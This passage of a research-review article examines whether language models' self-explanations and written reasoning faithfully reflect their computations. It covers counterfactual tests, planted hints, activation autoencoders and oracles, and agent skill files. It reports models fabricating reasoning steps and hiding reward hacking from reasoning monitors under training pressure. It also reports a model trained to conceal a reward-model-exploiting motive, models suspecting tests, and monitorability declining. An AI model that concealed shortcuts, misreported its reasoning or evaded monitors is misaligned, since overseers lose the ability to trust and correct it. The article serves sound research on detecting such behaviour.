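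Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models this way. They simplified three prediction tasks enough to try every possible input. In one task, a model saw only a person's age, from 17 to 96, and one of 24 levels of education, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers asked about all 1,920 combinations (80 ages × 24 education levels), so they knew exactly where a model's answer changed from no to yes. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

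A counterfactual explanation is *valid* if the changed input changes the model's answer, and *minimal* if no smaller change would do so. A valid explanation can still be nearly useless. For example, a doctor who asks why a model rated a patient as high risk learns very little from hearing that a healthy 20-year-old woman would have been at low risk.

| | Asked for any change that flips the answer | Asked for the smallest such change |
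|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations on the income task, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Explanations that found the smallest change exactly, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot of valid explanations by OpenAI's o3 on heart disease | 50% of the largest possible change | 2% of the largest possible change |

When any change that altered the answer would do, the models made large changes. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the biggest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When the models had to find the smallest change that would alter the answer, they usually changed too little, and the answer stayed the same. Changing too little is worse for the doctor, because the explanation is then false.

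The researchers ruled out some simple causes. A model's verdicts might depend on the wording of the question, so they reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the explanations that had failed, 91.4% failed in every version. The problem also wasn't always an inability to measure the size of a change, since o3 picked the closest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials.

The models seem to lack the ability to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of written reasoning by one model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and found no explicit attempt to do so. The model often wrote about the decision as if another model had made it. Instructions to predict its own answers step by step raised the share of valid explanations only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Binder and colleagues' models could predict their own answers to some extent, but only after training on that task. Ordinary training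 never rewards a model for predicting what it would write in another conversation.

These models are now old, but the more capable ones among them were not clearly better at the task, and neither were the ones that reasoned in writing.

### How many wrong predictions an explanation corrects

Harry Mayne also led *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the 2026 study in which a second model guesses how the first will judge a slightly different patient. Its results are more favourable to self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the guesser's errors that an explanation removes:

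normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the guessers were right 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them. Their error rate fell from 27.50% to 17.95%, a 34.7% reduction, which is the model's score. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made every guess correct, and a negative score would mean that they caused more errors than they prevented.

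Across 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Each model answered questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and five other models guessed its answers to new cases. These cases came from the same datasets and mostly differed from the original in one or two features. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but size and price made no clear difference among the leading commercial models.

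Despite these averages, some explanations were misleading. For 5.8% to 15.1% of predictions, depending on the model, all five guessers were wrong after reading the explanation. The average gain also varied by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

In the income task, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age didn't. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used complicated information, and gives little sign that they were hiding a prejudice.

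Part of the gain has nothing to do with a model's knowledge of itself. Without an explanation, the guessers too often expected the answer to change. One of them, Qwen3-32B, predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where there was none, but in only 20.4% after reading the explanation. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have a similar effect, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, these replacements produced a gain of 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations.

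The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. That small advantage is consistent with special access, but another model's explanation provided most of the gain.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the person had joined, while Claude listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. The researchers then asked about an employee with more education and more time at the company, and the two models gave different answers. All five guessers predicted each model's answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and wrongly when given the other model's.

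The models sometimes answer the same question differently, so no explanation could have brought the score to 100%. A guesser who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 77.8%, while the guessers reached 35.6% with its explanations.

### Why the two studies can both be right

When a model cites a patient's age and blood pressure as reasons for concern, it names two factors and implies the direction of their effect. A reader can then guess that the model will rate a younger man as being at lower risk, and a correct guess raises the normalised gain. Finding the smallest change that would alter the answer also requires knowing how the factors combine and the threshold at which the answer changes, perhaps a blood pressure of 121.

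The overshooting explanations fit this account. To make a house more expensive, o3 correctly added bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area, but it couldn't identify how much was enough. People often have the same kind of knowledge about themselves. A house buyer may know that they would pay more for a garden without knowing how small the garden would have to be for them to turn the house down.

So a doctor could reasonably use a self-explanation as a hint about which factors mattered. But to find out how far the pressure would have to fall, the doctor would do better to give the model several lower values, each in a new conversation.

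Neither test would have exposed Claude's false account of addition. A guesser that can add already knows the answer to 36 + 60 will be 96, so its accuracy without an explanation is 100% and the formula for the gain divides by zero. The counterfactual explanation "If the second number had been 60, I would have answered 96" is valid and minimal whichever method the model uses.

### Reasoning written before the answer

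Written reasoning seems a better record of how a model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads its own steps as it continues. Anthropic's tracing shows this is true in some cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, its activations represented the square root of 64, a step it would need.

The same model also had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine on its own. In one attempt it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. In another, the user said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and then multiplied by 5 to get 4. Inside the network, it had started from the user's 4 and divided by 5 to find a cosine that would fit. When the researchers suggested a different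 answer, the model adjusted its steps to reach that one.

The model used the written 0.8 to reach its final answer, since it multiplied that number by 5, but the text misrepresents where the 0.8 came from. Each step in a chain of reasoning can contribute to the next even when the model wrote it only because it had already settled on the conclusion.

### Planted hints

An easier way to look for such cases is to add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing several solved multiple-choice questions, with the options arranged so that the correct answer was always A. On the next question, the models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave arguments about the question to support the choice and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

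In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to newer models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model answers C without a hint but A when the hint favours A, it has probably used the hint. An honest record of its reasoning should include this, but the models often left it out.

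The comparison requires some care, because a model might have switched from C to A by chance. It also can show only that the reasoning left out the professor's remark. The arguments the reasoning does contain may have influenced the answer too.

Mayne and colleagues object that the test stops working as models improve. Suppose an old model follows a misleading hint on 40 questions out of 100, and its successor on only two. Forty answers are enough for a fair estimate of how often the old model admits using a hint, but two are too few to tell us much about the successor. The successor may still be just as likely to leave out other influences that nobody planted. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test specifically for the faithfulness of reasoning.

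### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn points without doing the task as intended, and they often discuss these shortcuts in their reasoning. If developers penalise a model for this discussion, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. If the shortcut still earns points, the model scores higher by continuing to use it without mentioning it.

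Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the model seems to have learned to mention its shortcuts less often. The scoring had access to the model's written reasoning, which put direct pressure on what the model wrote there. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model did not mention about 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run, and about 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.

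Anyone who searched the model's reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the total number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801.

In a comparable run where the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although the estimate of the effect's size comes from one small run.

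A model's reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody has penalised the model for what it writes there. The model that learned to approve loans by nationality never mentioned nationality, though it faced no penalty for doing so.

### Newer models write down less of what they do

Written reasoning is still useful for catching misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more.

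But a model only has to write down the steps it can't do silently. Claude Opus 4.5 can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing 21 or 42, whereas a weaker model might need to write both. As models get better at this, a reader sees fewer of the steps. In November 2026, Wang and others at OpenAI reported that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pre-training. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

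The decline also shows in a released model. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the reasoning of its Astra model contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

The institute also found that newer models can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to, though this doesn't mean they do so unprompted. This is a separate problem from models needing fewer written steps, which leaves little reasoning to read. A model with good control could write a full but misleading account. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control of this kind, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

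### Do any of these tests measure faithfulness?

Some researchers doubt that self-explanations can be faithful at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Sarkar's argument that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to that process. On this view, when Claude is asked how it added 36 and 59, it just generates text that is likely to follow the question.

Sarkar is right that a model has no separate faculty for explaining, but it may still have access to information about how it reached an answer. As a model writes an explanation, its attention steps can draw on activations from earlier positions, including those where it worked out the answer. The experiments with planted concepts show that a model's reports can depend on such activations. Claude seems not to have used them when it described carrying, but that finding covers only one task and took an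 experiment to establish.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that the existing tests don't suit language models. Many of these tests change the input and watch the output, and they rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020:

- *Models that give the same answers reason in the same way.* A language model may give different answers, and different explanations, when someone runs it twice on the same question. A single run therefore proves little.
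- *A model that decides similarly on similar inputs is reasoning similarly.* What counts as similar is hard to say, because deleting a comma can change a language model's answer.
- *Each part of the input makes its own contribution.* If so, removing the important words should change the answer. But a model may still recognise a negative review after every negative word has gone.

The first two objections are reasons to repeat a test and vary its wording. Both of Mayne's studies did some of this, and their results are hard to dismiss as noise. Most of the failed counterfactual explanations still failed under 50 wordings, and inconsistent answers accounted for less than half of the shortfall in Qwen3-32B's gain.

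An explanation can be faithful even if the model gives the same answer without the words the explanation credits, although Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest otherwise. A review might call a film both "dreadful" and "a waste of money", and either phrase could be enough for a negative verdict. Deleting "dreadful" would then change nothing, even if the model had relied on it. To find out whether it had, one would have to delete each phrase separately and then both together.

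They also warn that an edited text may look so odd that the model refuses to answer, or may contain patterns the model can exploit. The 2026 prediction study avoids much of this by taking its new cases from real records, but that works only where such records exist.

Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to treat a self-explanation as an argument for a person to weigh rather than as a record of what the model did. A doctor can check a model's reasons against the patient's notes, whether or not those reasons produced the diagnosis. This works for a single decision that an expert reviews. It helps less in deciding whether to let the model handle the next thousand patients, because a good argument for one diagnosis doesn't show what the model will rely on in the others. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they still need the kind of faithfulness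 test they find lacking.

Tracing the network avoids many of these difficulties because it can reveal a false explanation even when all the answers are correct. But it is slow. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that a person needed several hours to understand what its method showed about a prompt of a few dozen words.

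## Can a separately trained translator say what the model itself does not?

The Jacobian lens is much quicker than tracing a network, but it gives only single words. Researchers can also train a language model to read activations and describe them in sentences. Because the translator is a separate copy, it can describe what an activation contains even if the original model would never mention it.

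### From an activation to text and back

Nobody knows the right description of an activation, so there are no correct answers to train a translator on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get round this by testing whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Their natural language autoencoder uses three copies of one model:

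1. The *target* is the model they want to understand, and its weights stay fixed. They run it on a text and copy one activation, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The *verbalizer* receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces a list of numbers meant to match the activation.

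Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce this error. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to produce descriptions that lead to small errors more often.

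A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation among its input words. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read the openings of many texts and list what a model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next word. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. They then started training on the rebuilding error.

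### How much of an activation the text recovers

The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. Given their descriptions, the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The squared errors are 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, which average 0.2. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

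The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. A network can therefore recover most of the variation in an activation from a few hundred words of English.

Variance measures the size of a pattern, not its importance, so explaining 60% to 80% of the variance doesn't mean that 60% to 80% of what a model knows fits into words. In Gurnee and colleagues' swaps, the part of a concept that controlled what the model said held only 6–7% of the variance, so the unexplained 20% to 40% could include something essential. A higher fraction of variance explained (FVE) also doesn't mean that a model's descriptions are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers knew to be relevant.

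The reconstructor also started as a copy of the target, so a mention of Korean chronicles produces much the same activations in both. How long a description needs to be depends on what information the reader already has, and a person could not rebuild the activations from the same text.

Each description also covers only one moment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their method does not reveal the algorithm a model uses or how its representations combine from layer to layer. For the table lookup with Greek letters, a description might mention the 7 without explaining that it came from subtracting 5 from 12.

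### Training does not require a true description

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the text is readable or true. The verbalizer and reconstructor could therefore develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Starting from summaries helps prevent this, as does penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

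Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing got steadily worse during training, and the researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

Readable text can still be unfaithful. The verbalizer is a capable language model and might infer things that the target did not. For example, if an activation encodes a set of symptoms, the verbalizer could name the disease even though the target never inferred it. Training would discourage this only if naming the disease made the reconstruction worse. A high FVE therefore can't establish that a description is faithful, and the researchers also tested the descriptions in other ways.

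### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break. Claude then wrote about a "ferocious mouse".

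This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were muddled, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made Claude more likely to write that word without changing any plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation just after the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". Adding the resulting difference to Claude's activations made odd answers much more common, and worked better than adding a random list of numbers. The edit concerned the reward, not the choice of number, so the description had probably captured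 something that influenced Claude's choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

### Tracing a switch into Russian

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language for no apparent reason. One user who got a reply in Russian had mentioned vodka, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still replied in Russian. In all five conversations they examined, each ending in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before Claude used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

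Claude seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real language was not English. The researchers guessed that its training data included prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

The descriptions led to a correct prediction about something outside the network, which is strong evidence that they were informative. It doesn't show that every sentence in them is reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other means.

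In one test, Claude used a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translator's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a trace of the network confirmed this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the reported answer, not at the words before it, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

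### The auditing game

For a more systematic test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. An auditor, which is also a language model, wins by discovering that the model's odd habits exploit what it learned about reward models.

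Anthropic reports that auditors with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data. Auditors without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model. The autoencoder mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious study. It may have supplied some of that knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activations. An auditor who wants to expose the motive can use the answer either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the verbalizer translates accurately. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but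 not reward models. When auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, they found the study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no advantage.

### Suspicions that Claude did not write down

Developers test models in invented situations, and a model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had a chance to do damage while writing code, for instance by deleting important files. The descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

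Nobody can compare these percentages with what Claude actually suspected, so the researchers varied the conditions to see whether the percentages would change. They generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They rose when the researchers added a pattern associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it.

In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, however, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Claude's own writing did. The researchers sampled only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response, and probably missed the relevant ones. The measure can therefore help to compare tests, but it doesn't give the true rate of suspicion in any of them.

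### True themes with false details

The autoencoder's most typical mistake is to get the subject right and the details wrong. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. A description of the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The researchers checked many descriptions against the original texts and found that claims about themes were correct more often than claims about names or quotations.

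One reason may be that a false detail can still help the reconstructor. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still points it towards Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training, so the details did not become more accurate as FVE improved.

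Repetition is a somewhat better guide, since a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But all these checks concern claims about the input text. A reader can see that the prompt mentions no white jacket, but has no similar way to tell whether the verbalizer has wrongly attributed a suspicion or a plan to the model.

### Asking questions about an activation

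An autoencoder's description may not mention the property its user is interested in. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions in English about activations, such as whether the text is positive. The training used about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a chatbot's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were exercises in predicting the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

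In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a model secretly followed a coded instruction, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. A much simpler method, which has the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is", did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret the researchers tested.

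*Building Better Activation Oracles* notes that in many such tests, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as an outside observer would. Singh and colleagues raised a similar objection to tests of introspection whose answers could be predicted from the input. A better test requires information that is not in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles for three open models used the activations to name facts such as her favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained models. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. But the fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of direct, open-ended questions about these people. The oracles may have done worse because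 a model does not retrieve a person's favourite food until asked about it, just as Claude represented the number of characters in a line only when it had to report it.

Oracles also answer when they have little to go on, and the question itself can suggest a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by 10 percentage points. When they asked why a model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder is given no question that could suggest an answer, so its mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

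*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training oracles on better conversations, text the target model wrote, and activations from several layers at once. According to the paper, the largest gains should come from a better version of the task that needs no labelled answers.

### Does a model explain itself best?

Both kinds of translator usually start as copies of the model they describe. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether starting from a copy helps. They used existing laboratory methods to answer questions about a target model, then fine-tuned that model and several others to give the same answers.

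Some questions were about what kind of text activates an internal feature. For a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer would be city names. The table shows how well different models described the features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first score measures agreement with reference descriptions. The second score, for complete activations, measures how well a description predicts where in a text similar activations occur.

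| Model writing the descriptions | Features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations first matched to the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B described itself better than either Qwen or a Llama model almost nine times its size described it. Li and colleagues think this is because a model can more easily interpret activations that resemble its own. The larger Llama improved considerably after they taught it to convert the 8B model's activations into its own format.

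Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, did as well as the target itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which matches what Song and colleagues found when they compared very similar models. It isn't special access in the strict sense, because a closely related model can share it.

A copy of the model is still a sensible choice for its translator. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

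The researchers also trained models to predict what would happen if someone removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. Qwen3 8B gave a fully correct prediction about itself 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same task. Before training, Qwen scored 8.9%, mostly because it predicted that removing the hint would make no difference. Models may therefore fail to mention hints in their written reasoning partly because they lack training. But these hints all had one simple form, and Li and colleagues advise checking such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

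### New words for machine concepts

All these tools write in ordinary words, but a model may represent something that has no name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, it might have a hidden trigger that other tools can detect but the model cannot state.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that familiar words hide the difference. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", a single network unit whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive. The name encourages people to assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what the unit represents.

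One objection is that a long enough description in existing words should be able to express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of using the word. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". Their argument is therefore mainly about length and convenience, and doesn't settle whether some machine concepts are impossible to describe.

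The researchers added new words to Gemma, a Google model. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged.

When a new word replaced "ensure" in requests for long answers, Gemma often produced the requested length, which it never did with "ensure". Another new word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma usually chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have had a 69% chance. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

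In both cases, a person was communicating a human idea to the model, but a third word was meant to convey the model's own idea of a good answer. Gemma scored several of its answers to each request, and the researchers trained the word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave those answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good.

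When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma declined to provide unsafe recipes. The answers it had scored lowest often included refusals, so the new word showed something about its standards that the English word "good" might not have shown.

To learn what the new word means, a person still has to study what Gemma writes in response to it. The list of numbers has meaning only for the model, and the researchers interpreted it by noticing refusals and rich language, which English already has words for. The experiment shows that a new word can refer to a machine concept, but not that people can learn a concept they previously lacked. An earlier chess study, which Hewitt and colleagues cite, gives better evidence that they can. Researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

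### What Anthropic uses these tools for

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving easier.

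The work has become more urgent because models write down less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. Investigations of serious misbehaviour also often depend on knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text. But the 2026 autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to translate every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can point investigators to a problem, as they did with the Russian replies, but in that case the faulty training data confirmed the explanation.

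## Can a person or another model learn a skill from a model's account of it?

An accurate description of a model's activations may not help someone learn to do what the model does. To find out whether a description helps, researchers need to test it on a reader who lacks the skill, which is called a transfer test. The largest set of these tests comes from software, where the readers are AI agents.

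Agents often work from instruction files, which developers call "skills" although each is only an attempt to put a skill into words. Each file explains in ordinary language how to do one kind of task, such as estimating flood risk from river data, and may come with small programs and reference notes. The agent first sees only the file's name and a short summary, and opens the rest if the file seems likely to help.

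### Files by people and files by models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no file, with files that people had written, and with files that the model had written for itself. An automatic check determines whether the agent has completed each task. The human-written files must cover a whole class of tasks and must not contain the answer to any particular one.

The current version has 87 tasks. The model writes its files in one session and attempts the task in another, so in the second session it should have only the text to work from.

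| Agent and model | No file | File by the model | File by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Human files added 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while the models' own files cost them 8.1 to 11.5.

In one task, agents had to identify which river stations had flooded, using data from the US Geological Survey. Without a file, they made up a threshold or fitted the wrong curve, and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the human-written file, which named the statistical distribution that the Survey uses for floods and explained how to fit it. The models' training data had probably included this distribution, but they failed to identify it as the one to use here. An expert who realises that the reader lacks such knowledge can supply it in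 a sentence.

However, the choice of tasks favored the human-written files. The benchmark's rules called for tasks that are much easier with a file, and reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. The gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary selection of tasks.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, from February 2026, the files that models wrote for themselves lowered their scores by only 1.3 points on average. Surveys such as *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still repeat that figure. In that version, the agent wrote its files and then solved the task in the same session. It could still see the reasoning behind the files, so a vague or missing instruction did little harm. Separating the sessions removes this help and makes the comparison more like a real transfer test. But the models and some of the tasks also changed, and GPT-5.2 had already lost 5.6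 points under the old design, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

### Unread files and confident errors

Jiang and colleagues attribute the early loss to wrong or overly specific rules of thumb in the files. Li and colleagues examined individual runs of the later version and found that in 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the files.

They had picked runs with extreme differences between conditions, so this is not an estimate for all runs. Both agents scored more than 11 points lower with the files than without them, even though a file can't mislead an agent that doesn't read it. Either the files lowered scores a lot in the runs where agents read them, or something else about the set-up lowered the scores. The drop is therefore a poor measure of how badly models write.

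With Claude Code, both sessions shared the same trial, so writing the instructions could use up the time for solving the task. In one trial, the model produced a correct 3D file while preparing its instructions. Because it had been told not to solve the task yet, it left the file in a temporary folder, and the trial ended before it could submit anything.

When agents did read the files, they sometimes trusted them too much. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model's file listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and included a program that converted them. Both solvers ran the program without considering any other unit, and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written file included a warning against this assumption. Assuming millimetres was at least defensible, since the maintainers later changed the check to accept them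 too.

The clearest success for a model's own file came from giving the solver the answers for one case. While writing the file, the model had access to the application it would later have to repair, and it listed the faulty components by name. The file did not explain how to find such faults elsewhere, so it did not teach the skill.

### What models remove from an expert's file

Models also damage a good file when they edit it without trying it out. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, gave models an expert's file and asked them to find problems and improve it thirty times in a row, with no task to try and no results to look at. Agents running on the same models then used the rewritten files.

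Across six models, the average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite of the files and by 14.6 after the thirtieth. On a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no file.

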